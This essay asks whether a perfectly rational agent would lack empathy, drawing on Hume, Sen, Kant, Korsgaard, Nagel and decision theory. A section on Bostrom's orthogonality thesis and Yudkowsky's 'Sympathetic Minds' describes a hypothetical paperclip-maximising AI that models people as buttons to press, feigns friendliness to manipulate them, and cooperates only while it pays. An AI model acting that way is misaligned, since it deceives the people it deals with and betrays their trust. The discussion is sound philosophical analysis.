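# Whether rationality is enough: empathy and emotion in human and artificial agents

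## What rationality, emotion and empathy mean here

Rationality, broadly, is thinking and choosing well given one's goals, evidence and reasons. Empathy is the capacity to understand or share what someone else feels. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about how emotion relates to reason. According to *Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet, 2025), Plato and Aristotle opposed emotion to reason and blamed it for much irrational conduct, and the Stoics thought people should educate, control or even eradicate most of their emotions. In the eighteenth century, David Hume rejected the idea that reason ought to rule the passions. Most emotion theorists now hold that emotions play an important role in decision-making, but they still dispute whether emotions make decisions more or less rational.

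Suppose an adviser never makes a mistake in reasoning. A woman asks him whether she should move her father, who has dementia, out of the care home he knows and into a cheaper one. The adviser finds out what she wants, reads the research on such moves, estimates the chance that the father will settle, and recommends whichever option best serves her aims. He knows that the father may spend months frightened and confused, but he feels nothing about this or about anyone else's suffering. Is anything wrong with the advice, or with the adviser?

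If the daughter told the adviser that her father's comfort matters to her, the adviser has already taken it into account, and a kinder adviser with the same information might well recommend the same thing. If she didn't mention it, the adviser may never bring it up. Many people would fault him for that, but it isn't easy to say what kind of fault it is.

### Kinds of rationality

In *Foundations of Rationality*, Chater (2025) calls rationality one of the most central but least well defined concepts in cognitive science. Some researchers use the word to mean following standards of correct reasoning, while others use it almost interchangeably with intelligence or reasonableness. People arguing about whether rationality is "enough" can therefore be talking about different things.

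The thinnest notion is instrumental rationality, which means having consistent preferences and choosing the means that best serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Someone with a terrible end can still meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together perfectly.

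Epistemic rationality means believing in line with the evidence. A person who believes in astrology may have consistent beliefs, but she is epistemically irrational because the evidence does not support them. The adviser needs this kind of rationality when he estimates how likely the father is to settle. If he had played down the father's probable distress because the subject bored him, the daughter could criticize his reasoning without mentioning his feelings.

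Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, which may include reasons to have some ends rather than others. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a man who stakes his life savings on a horse race. His attitudes may not conflict with each other, but people call him irrational because he has strong reasons not to make the bet. Some philosophers, including Thomas Scanlon and John Broome, would use the word "rational" only for coherence. One argument for this uses the example of a woman about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Defenders of the substantive notion reply that rationality concerns only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available to her. Kiesewetter and Worsnip observe that it is unclear how far this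 dispute is about more than a label, since both sides agree that what one has most reason to do is a further question.

People who consult an adviser are usually asking that further question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what would cohere with an agent's attitudes from what she has reason to do, and connects the latter with deliberation and advice. How much the two differ depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, the madman really ought to press his button, and an adviser whose client cares nothing for her father omits nothing relevant by not mentioning his fear. On a value-based theory, some things matter whether or not anyone wants them. The father's fear would then count against the move even if the daughter never mentioned it, and the adviser's silence about it would make the advice defective.

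Decision theorists have a mathematical version of instrumental rationality, and much of the argument about "perfectly rational agents" concerns this version. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(option) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

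An agent maximises expected utility if she always prefers the option with the highest total when the value she places on each possible outcome is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up.

Suppose the daughter gives 100 to her father settling in the cheaper home, 0 to his being miserable there, and 60 to leaving him where he is. If he has a 50 per cent chance of settling, moving him has an expected utility of 50, so she should leave him where he is. At 70 per cent, the expected utility is 70 and she should move him. A second daughter cares only about the fees, apart from finding an unhappy father a slight nuisance. She gives 100 to the move if he settles, 95 if he does not, and 60 to staying, so she should move him even if he is certain to be miserable. Both women apply the same rule correctly and differ only in what they care about.

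The numbers come from choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. The first daughter's 60 similarly means that she would be indifferent between leaving her father in place and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that he settles.

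Such numbers exist only if her preferences meet certain conditions. One is transitivity, which means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she must like C at least as much as A. A person who breaks this rule may accept every trade in a series that leaves her with what she began with and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Critics dispute whether all rational preferences fit it, pointing to goods that nobody can compare and to reasonable aversion to risk.

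Two features of the theory matter for empathy. First, a utility function need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory traces the common misconception that it must be to the selfish preferences in so many economic models. An agent can give great weight to other people's suffering, or to whether an act involves lying, and still maximise expected utility. Second, utilities can't be compared between people without further assumptions. Two travellers may rank the three holidays, and lotteries over them, identically, even though the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller and from bad to quite bad for the other. An adviser who wants to weigh the father's fear against the daughter's savings therefore needs some other basis for comparing them. The theory also doesn't explain where an agent's ends come from. Nerantzi (2025)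 notes in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* that in the usual way of designing artificial intelligence, people assign the goals and the system pursues them as effectively as it can.

### Emotion, mood and feeling

An unmoved adviser lacks an emotion, and an emotion has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes six components of fear, using the stock example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous; her heart rate and blood pressure rise; she has an unpleasant feeling; her upper eyelids rise and her jaw drops; she tends to flee; and her attention fixes on the bear. An emotion, then, is roughly a short-lived state that is about something and usually combines an appraisal, a feeling, bodily change and a tendency to act. There are exceptions, since grief can last for years and sadness often moves people to do very little. Neither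 philosophers nor scientists agree on a definition.

An emotion is more than a bare feeling because it is about something. The hiker's fear is about the bear, and she can justify it by pointing to the bear. If the animal turns out to be a large dog asleep in the sun, her fear no longer fits its object and ought to fade. Nobody can justify the taste of chocolate or a pain in the lower back in that way. This difference is the basis of a standard objection to William James, who in 1884 identified emotion with the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. It is hard to see how the hiker's feeling of her own pounding heart could be a fear *of the bear*.

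Moods, unlike emotions, need not be about anything in particular. A person can simply be gloomy all week. Some philosophers, however, hold that a mood is about the whole world. Nerantzi adds that emotions are shorter and more intense than moods. Affect includes both, along with any other state that is good or bad for the person in it.

These distinctions make the adviser harder to describe than he first seemed. He can make the appraisal, since he will agree that months of fear are very bad for an old man. But he lacks the feeling, the bodily response and the urge to do something about it, so on most views he has no emotion. Some philosophers, as Tappolet explains, take emotions to be evaluative judgements, so that fearing something amounts to judging it dangerous. They would have to say that the adviser either has an emotion or does not sincerely make the judgement. Whether an agent can grasp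 that something is terrible while feeling nothing therefore depends partly on what emotions are.

### Empathy and compassion

"Empathy" covers several capacities, and an agent may have one without the others. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it or caring about it. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. Compassion is concern for another's welfare, and it does not require sharing their feelings.

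A person can understand what someone else feels without sharing the feeling or caring about it. A psychology student wrote to AskPhilosophers (2011), a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, to ask whether empathy is essential to morality, and noted that con artists and torturers may use it to do their work better. For example, a swindler who telephones a recent widow might hear that she is lonely, notice that she is embarrassed to admit it, and call on Sunday evenings because those are her worst hours. He may understand her feelings better than her own children do, but he does not share her loneliness or want to relieve it, since it makes the fraud possible.

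Affective empathy and compassion can also occur without each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes people so overwhelmed by another's pain that they can no longer attend to the person in pain. Their empathy has turned into personal distress, which is focused on themselves. Compassion can also arise without a matching feeling, since recognising that someone is in need may be enough to produce concern. Emotional contagion is a simpler response in which people take on a feeling without being aware that it began with someone else, as when they catch panic from a crowd or when newborns cry on hearing other newborns cry. Affective empathy in the full sense requires that awareness.

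In real life, a person can have several of these reactions at once. A guest at the funeral of a friend's child may feel sad because others are sad, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and also be upset at having to be there. Early researchers tended not to separate these reactions, so a finding about "empathy" is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the researchers measured.

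Hume and Adam Smith called the sharing of feelings "sympathy". The word "empathy" entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into". *Empathy and sympathy in ethics* argues that the idea of empathy was nonetheless essential to both men's writings. Psychologists today tend to use "sympathy" for concern *for* someone, and some writers reserve "compassion" for concern over grave misfortunes. A reader who applies the modern sense of "sympathy" to Hume will think he is writing about kindness when he is often writing about how feelings pass from one person to another.

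The unmoved adviser has a great deal of cognitive empathy and no affective empathy. It is harder to say whether he has compassion. Reducing suffering might be one of his own settled aims, and he might bring up the father's fear with every client who forgot to mention it. He would then do much of what a compassionate adviser does. Anyone who thinks compassion is an emotion will still say he has none, but must then explain what the missing feeling would add.

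### Three questions

There are three separate questions here: whether a perfectly rational agent must lack empathy, whether rationality is enough for good judgement, and whether pure rationality is worth aiming at. Answering one does not answer the others, though people often argue as if it did.

Whether a perfectly rational agent can have empathy does not settle whether rationality is enough for good judgement. If it can, as the definition of expected utility seems to allow, an adviser who reasons flawlessly and also feels for the father might judge well partly because of that feeling. If perfect rationality excludes empathy, the agent does not necessarily judge badly. To show that it does, someone would have to show that empathy contributes something that accurate knowledge of other people's feelings, together with the right aims, could not supply.

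Whether rationality is enough for good judgement also depends heavily on how rationality is defined. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, describes it as including "reasonable judgment", and on that kind of definition the answer is almost certainly yes. If rationality is only instrumental, the answer is clearly no, because the man with the nuclear button can be fully rational and still have terrible judgement. The case worth arguing about is an agent with decent aims, accurate beliefs and sound reasoning who feels nothing. Real examples are hard to find. Psychopaths might seem to qualify, since their personality disorder is marked by shallow affect, callousness and lack of remorse. But as the student who wrote to AskPhilosophers pointed out, they also seem to be poor at practical reasoning, so their conduct does not show whether the lack of feeling or the poor reasoning is to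 blame.

Whether pure rationality is worth having is another separate question. A purely rational agent might judge perfectly well and still have a character that nobody should want, because judging well is only one part of a life. A client might also reasonably want an adviser to be as close to purely rational as he can, for an hour and on one subject, without wanting him for a friend. Gordon Marino, the philosopher who answered the student, treated the two issues separately. He supposed that Kant would say a person without empathy could be morally good and that Hume would disagree, and he granted that such a person could conceivably avoid every transgression. But he thought that someone without fellow feeling could not lead a good life, because that person would be missing out on what it means to be human. This is one philosopher's brief judgement, and a defender of the unmoved adviser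 could accept all of it and still insist that the advice was sound.

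## The argument that a perfectly rational agent would lack empathy

People who say that a perfectly rational agent would have no empathy usually mean "rational" in the thin, instrumental sense. Their argument goes like this:

1. To be rational is to have consistent preferences and to choose effective means to one's ends.
2. Concern for other people is an end.
3. So nobody acquires concern for other people just by being rational.
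4. So a perfectly rational agent would have no concern for other people, and would lack empathy.

The last step doesn't follow. If the premises are true, a perfectly rational agent could lack concern for others, but it doesn't follow that it would. Love of music is also an end that nobody acquires just by being rational, yet a perfectly rational agent could still love music.

The argument also proves too much, because it would rule out selfishness as well as kindness. Comfort and survival are ends too, so an agent with only the ends that rationality gave her would have no reason to pursue them, or to do anything else. Anyone who pictures the perfectly rational agent as coldly selfish assumes that she cares about herself but not about others, and needs to justify treating the two concerns differently.

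An argument that a perfectly rational agent would lack empathy, not just that it could, needs an extra premise about the agent's goals. Many economic models assume that a rational agent pursues only its own interests. Popular fiction more often assumes that feelings impair reasoning. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue instead that a machine's goals might come from a source unrelated to caring about people.

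### Hume on reason and the passions

The best-known defence of the idea that reason concerns only means is Hume's, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argues that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what, and that neither moves anyone to act unless they already care about something. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debt. If he didn't care about the debt or anything that depended on it, the total would not move him to act.

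Hume also argues that a passion can't contradict reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thinks that anger, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing. In his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. Without such a mistake, he thinks, even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger is not being unreasonable.

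People quote Hume's remark about the scratched finger as if it described an extremely selfish person, but it supports selfishness no more than self-sacrifice. He immediately adds that it is also not contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he knows to be his own lesser good.

Hume's comparison with thirst is the weakest part of his case, since most theorists now think that emotions are about things. If pity represents someone as in a terrible state, a person who feels no pity may be missing something true. Hume's defenders can answer that she may know perfectly well how terrible the other person's state is and lack only a motive to help.

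Hume thought cool-headed people could still care about others. He counts benevolence and kindness to children among the "calm" passions, which influence what we do with so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. On this view, someone who imagines a perfectly reasonable person as fair and considerate has imagined a benevolent person without noticing the benevolence.

Kantians, who think that reason itself can require concern for others, reject the means-only view, as do defenders of substantive rationality. But the view is common in social science. A review in The New York Review of Books of the economist Amartya Sen's work explains that the view is appealing because we can understand and predict what people will do only if they act in ways that promote their purposes. The reviewer wonders why Iraq's ruler had not mined the bridges over the Tigris if he wanted to make an invasion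 difficult, which is puzzling whether or not one approves of his goals.

### Putting a number on concern

Suppose a farmer can spray her crop now, while her neighbour's bees are out, or wait until they are back in the hive. Spraying now (option A) earns her £10 and costs the neighbour £100. Waiting (option B) earns her £9 and costs him nothing. She ranks the options by adding her own gain to his, with his multiplied by a weight *w*:

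U = her gain + w × his gain

Option A is worth 10 − 100w, and option B is worth 9, so she prefers B when w is greater than 0.01. This means she will wait if she cares about a pound of his more than a hundredth as much as a pound of her own.

| Weight on the neighbour (w) | Value of A | Value of B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 20 | 9 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | A |
| 0.01 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9 | B |
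| 1 | −90 | 9 | B |

All of these farmers satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Once w is fixed, the formula gives every outcome a single number, so a farmer's preferences can't be circular. If she ranks gambles by their expected value on this scale, she also meets the theory's conditions on risk. By the theory's standards, the farmer who counts her neighbour's losses as equal to her own is no more rational than the one who gives them a negative weight and is pleased that the bees will die.

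Better information doesn't change this. Suppose the farmer puts the chance that spraying now will kill the bees at p. Option A is then worth 10 − 100wp, and she waits only if w is greater than 0.01/p. A farmer with a weight of 0.05 will spray if she thinks the chance is 10 per cent and wait if she learns that the bees are certain to die, but a farmer with a weight of 0 will spray whatever she learns. This is because, as with Hume's merchant, facts affect people's choices only when they bear on something those people already care about.

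Consistency does rule out unsteady concern, though. Suppose her weight is 0.05 when she can see the neighbour and 0 when she can't. While he is in view, she would pay up to £4 to switch from A to B, and once he has gone indoors she would pay up to £1 to switch back. She could pay twice and end up with the option she started with. One might call this irrational or say that her preferences changed. Either way, the problem comes from her concern being unsteady, and she could avoid it as easily by always caring as by never caring.

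The weight measures how much the neighbour's losses count in the farmer's choice, not what she feels. A farmer who gives those losses a high weight may not share her neighbour's distress, and one who gives them a weight of 0 still needs to predict his anger if it could affect her plans. Lacking concern is therefore different from lacking empathy, but the argument depends on equating them.

### Sen on the self-interested maximiser

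A weight of 0 has a long history in economics. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth wrote that the "first principle of Economics" was that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, asks why Edgeworth built a theory on a principle he did not believe, since he thought that real people were mostly "impure" egoists. One reason is that Edgeworth thought the principle was close enough to the truth in war and trade. Another is that economists wanted to know whether people who pursued only their own interests could bring about a good result for everyone by trading with each other. To answer that question, they had to assume self-interest in the model, but they had not discovered that reason requires it.

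Another argument reaches the same assumption by definition. If a person chooses x over y, the economist says that she has "revealed" a preference for x and gives x the higher utility. As Sen points out, anyone whose choices are consistent then appears to maximise her own utility, even a "raving altruist". The farmer who waits for the bees maximises U, but U is "her" utility only in the sense that it describes her choices, so maximising it doesn't show that she was looking after herself. The £1 she gives up may still be a sacrifice, even if a formula predicts that she will give it up.

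Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A person has sympathy, in his sense, when someone else's suffering makes her worse off. She has a commitment when she acts on someone's behalf for a reason that does not depend on her own welfare, and she may make herself worse off by doing so. In Sen's example, you have sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick. You have a commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you any worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

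Sympathy is fairly easy to fit into a theory of self-interest, because helping a victim also relieves the helper's own distress. Commitment is harder, because a person who acts on it may knowingly choose what is worse for her. Nor is commitment a lapse of reason, since Sen says that it does not require reasoning but does not exclude it.

An economist could reply that commitments can go into the utility function, and formally this may often work. Sen objects that a single ranking must then represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to be done and her actual choices. Someone whose choices fit such a ranking may be consistent, but if she sees no difference between these things, Sen says, she "must be a bit of a fool". If she kept a promise by giving up something she wanted, she couldn't describe what she was doing.

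This is a good reason to reject the premise that rational agents are selfish, but not to think that they must have commitments, and Sen does not claim otherwise. He saw little merit in debating the "proper" definition of rationality, though he thought a definition that made only self-interest rational was arbitrarily narrow. The unmoved adviser could have a commitment in Sen's sense and take the father's side without being any worse off himself.

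### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Under his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

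Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that could alter itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If Hume is right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, the thesis is easy to defend, because learning alone could not give the machine a new goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have stronger desires that override them.

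*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists brilliant scientists and mathematicians who did or supported terrible things, as a hint that the thesis is true. They include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs. These cases show that high intelligence does not guarantee decent goals in people. But a few examples can't show that intelligence and goals are unrelated, and these men may have cared deeply about some people.

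A serious objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that anyone who really understood them would be moved by them. Philosophers call the second claim moral internalism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, includes the statement that "moral internalism is false" in his version of the thesis, which Caplan (2016) quotes. Yudkowsky had challenged Caplan, an economist, to say which claims he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

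Bostrom replies more cautiously that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on, a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to understand them. He makes the same point with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging his life so that all his pain fell on Tuesdays.

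Bostrom's reply succeeds in defending his thesis about intelligence, but it does so by allowing that the paperclip maker may not be fully rational. This makes the thesis harder to use in an argument about perfect rationality. If full rationality includes responding to moral reasons, the paperclip maker is very capable but not perfectly rational, so it is not an example of a perfectly rational agent that lacks concern for others.

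The objection can also be made without mentioning moral facts. Perhaps nobody can fully understand agony without feeling something like it, or feel it without wanting it to stop. An agent unmoved by other people's agony would then lack some knowledge of the world. But a torturer may vividly remember his own worst pain. That knowledge makes him want his own pain to stop, and it would take a further step to make him want other people's pain to stop.

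Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it establishes only what is possible. Bostrom says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects ruthlessness from some kinds of powerful optimiser. If they are right, the machines people build may well lack concern for others, but that would result from how they were engineered and would not follow from their rationality.

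### The emotionless reasoner as a caricature

Many people would say more simply that a perfectly rational agent lacks empathy because it has no emotions at all. They may be thinking of Mr Spock, the half-Vulcan character in *Star Trek*. Vulcans suppress their feelings and live by logic. In her talk *The Straw Vulcan*, Galef (2011) argues that Spock is a caricature of a rational person. In one episode, his shuttle crashes on a planet and he tries to frighten off the inhabitants with a show of force. He expects them to see that they are outgunned and run away, but they get angry and attack, and he complains that their reaction was illogical.

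Galef argues that Spock has ignored years of evidence about how others behave. He is irrational both because his beliefs are inaccurate and because his plans fail as a result. In this report's terms, he has too little cognitive empathy. A perfectly rational officer would have expected the anger, even if he had never felt any himself.

Galef also argues that people need emotion to make decisions. Spock is right that anger or love can wreck a person's judgement, but a decision requires a goal, and Galef says that people have goals only because they have emotions. An agent who cared about nothing would be indifferent to every outcome. Reasoning can also change feelings. A woman who is angry with her husband for not asking about her presentation may realise that she never told him it was important. Galef thinks that a person can, to some extent, make herself more compassionate by reading about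 refugees and imagining her own family in their place.

Yudkowsky (2007) similarly says in *Feeling Rational* that he knows of no theorem of probability theory that requires him to look ice-cold. He calls an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs or careless thinking. This applies to calm as well as fear, so it would be irrational to stay calm as a hot iron approaches your face because you think it is cool. He adds that people's feelings may grow stronger when they stop hiding from unpleasant facts. Stairs (2008), a philosopher answering a question from the public, says that rationality would exclude emotion only if we defined it that way, and that a definition which made it irrational to seek love or cry at a tragedy would be "poor and perverse".

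This shows that a rational agent can have feelings, but not that it must have them. Yudkowsky's test is close to the first of Hume's two, since it rules out emotions that rest on mistakes. Someone who sees a child crying, correctly believes that the child is lost and terrified, and feels nothing would pass this test, because her calm doesn't rest on a false belief.

Galef's claim that goals come from emotions is plausible for people, especially if "emotion" includes Hume's calm passions. If it held for every agent, an agent without emotions would have no goals, so it could be neither selfish nor altruistic. But it is less clear that the claim does hold for every agent. A program that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips they contain has a goal in the sense that decision theory requires, and it may feel nothing about paperclips.

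### Modelling feelings as a tool

Yudkowsky (2009) takes up such an agent in a later essay, *Sympathetic Minds*. He suggests that people predict each other by using their own brains as models. Another person's brain is far too complicated to work out from scratch, but people can put their own into a similar state and see what it does next. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy", and it is a way of achieving cognitive empathy. He uses "sympathy" to mean smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt, which is closer to affective empathy.

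Yudkowsky guesses that sympathy grew out of this way of predicting. A mother who winces when her child winces will help it in many situations, without needing an evolved definition of what the child wants. The same trait would later have helped people keep allies, since someone who shares a friend's pain will tend to avoid causing it. He presents this account as plausible and admits that his knowledge of anthropology is limited. He also relies on mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing, but his main point about machines doesn't depend on them.

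On this argument, a machine could predict people without empathy. It could build a model of a person's mind, study what the model does, and keep the model apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser that is not yet powerful enough to ignore human beings. It needs their help, so it works out what will please or anger them. He says that to such an agent, people are "just machines with pressable buttons". It may even smile when it makes a paperclip, if that helps it manipulate anyone who thinks of it as a friend.

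The maximiser might cooperate with us for a while. Yudkowsky thinks that unsympathetic aliens might trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisal. But they would do so only while it was the best way to get what they wanted, because they would have no sympathy for us to hold them back.

Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent might never develop shared feeling because it could make all the predictions it needed without it. Whether the agent would also be indifferent to people depends on its goal. If its goal were to relieve human suffering, it would still feel no pain when a child cried, but it would use its detached models of human minds to help the child.

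## Whether reason alone can require concern for others

The usual case for an unfeeling rational agent assumes that rationality consists of being consistent and choosing effective means to one's ends, so that no end is more rational than another. Moral rationalists reject this assumption and hold that moral requirements are, or follow from, requirements of reason. In their view, a person who is indifferent to other people's suffering has made an error in reasoning, whatever she wants. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement or moral motivation depends on emotion.

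*Self-interest*, a set of lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, turns this dispute into a classroom exercise. Students have to find a moral argument that no being could rationally reject. If rationalism is true, there is at least one such argument, and it might persuade even intelligent aliens. If sentimentalism is true, moral arguments persuade only beings who already have certain sentiments. The exercise is hard because an argument like "Torture hurts people, so don't torture them" will persuade only someone who minds people being hurt.

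### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume thought that no such argument could exist. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of his *Treatise*, he argues as follows:

1. Moral judgements move people to act, or stop them from acting.
2. Reason alone can do neither.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume argues that morality moves people, since nobody would bother to teach moral rules that had no influence on conduct. He adds that experience shows people do some things because they think them a duty and avoid others because they think them unjust.

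Hume's claim about reason relies on his earlier argument that reasoning affects conduct only by informing people about things they might want and how to get them. He now adds that mistakes about these things are not vices. He imagines a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly supposes that it is delicious, and tries to reach it in the wrong way. The man has made both of the mistakes that reasoning about action allows, and nobody would call him wicked. Hume also argues that if vice were only error, it would make no difference whether the error concerned an apple or a kingdom.

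Hume uses another example against philosophers who thought that reason detects wrongness as a relation between things, much as it detects relations between numbers. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows and kills the parent tree. The sapling is related to the oak as a murderous child is to its parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume answers the objection that the child chose to kill by saying that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. This answer is not very convincing, because much of what people judge is what the killer knew and intended.

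The main argument has a gap. The merchant's total moved him only because he already cared about his debt, and Hume's evidence about duty doesn't show that moral judgements work any differently. People who hold back from an injustice may already want to be just, in which case reason could supply the judgement and the desire could supply the motive. Hume therefore needs the stronger claim that moral judgements move people by themselves. Someone who sincerely believes that eating meat is wrong but orders a steak without any reluctance would be a counterexample, and psychopaths may be another.

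Many rationalists accept the stronger claim, so they have to dispute what Hume says about reason. Hume argues that passions can't be true or false and so can't conflict with reason, and he applies the same argument to actions. But a person can be unreasonable without believing anything false. Suppose a woman intends to catch the nine o'clock train, knows that she must leave now, and stays on the sofa. Most people would call this irrational, but Hume says that actions "cannot be reasonable or unreasonable". This is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of the means-only view of rationality, because that view requires people to take the means to their ends, and this is a requirement on what they do, not on what they believe. If there is one such requirement, there could be others, though showing this would take further argument.

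Hume adds that such an argument must identify a standard of right and wrong and show that the standard would influence every rational mind, because "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it".

### From one's own humanity to other people's

Kant tried to meet both demands by starting from what it is to choose for a reason. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that knowing by pure reason that something is right already gives me a reason to do it. His basic principle, the categorical imperative, applies to all rational beings regardless of what they want. He stated it in several ways, and two of them bear most directly on concern for others.

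Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. For example, a man who needs money might plan to borrow it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in his position did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would fail, so he is relying on other people not to do the same. By contrast, a world in which everyone followed a policy of never helping anyone could exist. But Kant argues that a rational person couldn't will such a world, because she has ends of her own and may need other people's help to achieve them.

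A rich and healthy man might sincerely give up all claim to help in return for never having to provide any, and it is hard to see how he contradicts himself. A Kantian can answer that no human being is secure enough to make that trade rationally, but this makes the man's mistake look like imprudence rather than a failure of concern for others.

The formula of humanity comes closer to requiring concern for others. Under it, people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means roughly the capacity to set ends and choose for reasons. The man who makes the false promise treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not agree to what the man is actually doing. Treating someone as an end also involves giving some weight to her goals. But an egoist can still ask why she has to value this capacity in other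 people.

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, offers an answer in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by drawing on a description under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a doctor or a friend.
3. A person could give up any one of these descriptions, but without any of them she would have no reason to do anything.
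4. She needs such descriptions because she is a reflective being who has to act for reasons. In other words, she needs them because of her humanity.
5. So if she thinks she has reasons at all, she must value her own humanity.
6. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too.

Critics often attack the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. A father can value his daughter because she is his without valuing every child as much, and an egoist might value her own humanity in the same way. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. Suppose a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. On her view, he can't hear this as mere noise. He will see that in your place he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop, so he must admit that you are giving him one. This will trouble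 a tormentor who would resent the same treatment, but one who would merely dislike it can understand why you want him to stop without agreeing that he has any reason to.

### Nagel and the impartial standpoint

Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from the reason people have to avoid their own pain. The philosopher Adrian Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism* that pure altruism, for Nagel, is the direct influence of one person's interest on another's actions, simply because that interest is itself a reason for the other person to act. Nagel does not use "altruism" to mean self-sacrifice or warm feelings.

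Suppose a man has a migraine and his neighbour is playing loud music. Applied to him, Nagel's argument would run as follows:

1. The man thinks there is a reason for the noise to stop.
2. He can also think about the situation impersonally, as one in which somebody has a migraine and somebody else is playing music. This leaves out only which of the two he is.
3. If the pain seemed to matter only when he thought of it as his own, he would be treating himself as real in a way that other people are not. This would be a practical version of solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists.
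4. So the migraine must be a reason for the noise to stop whoever has it, and the neighbour has that reason too.

An egoist can avoid this conclusion without being a solipsist. She can say that each person has a reason to relieve only their own pain. She applies this rule to everyone and believes that other people are as real as she is. According to Korsgaard's summary, Nagel holds that whatever is good *for* a particular person must also be good absolutely, from everyone's point of view. The egoist agrees that relief is good for the man with the migraine but denies that this makes it good absolutely.

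Nagel's view is most persuasive about pain. Someone in agony thinks that the pain is terrible and ought to stop, and this seems just as true of anyone else's agony. He doesn't usually think the pain is bad because it is happening to *him*. The view is less persuasive about personal ambitions. Nagel later accepted that if he badly wanted to climb Kilimanjaro, this would not give other people a reason to want him to succeed, but he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

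Piper also asks whether Nagel can do without the ordinary model of motivation, in which people act on a belief only if they also have a relevant desire. A person who dwells on how real a stranger's pain is may find the thought unbearable and walk away. If so, recognising that other people are real is not enough to make someone help them.

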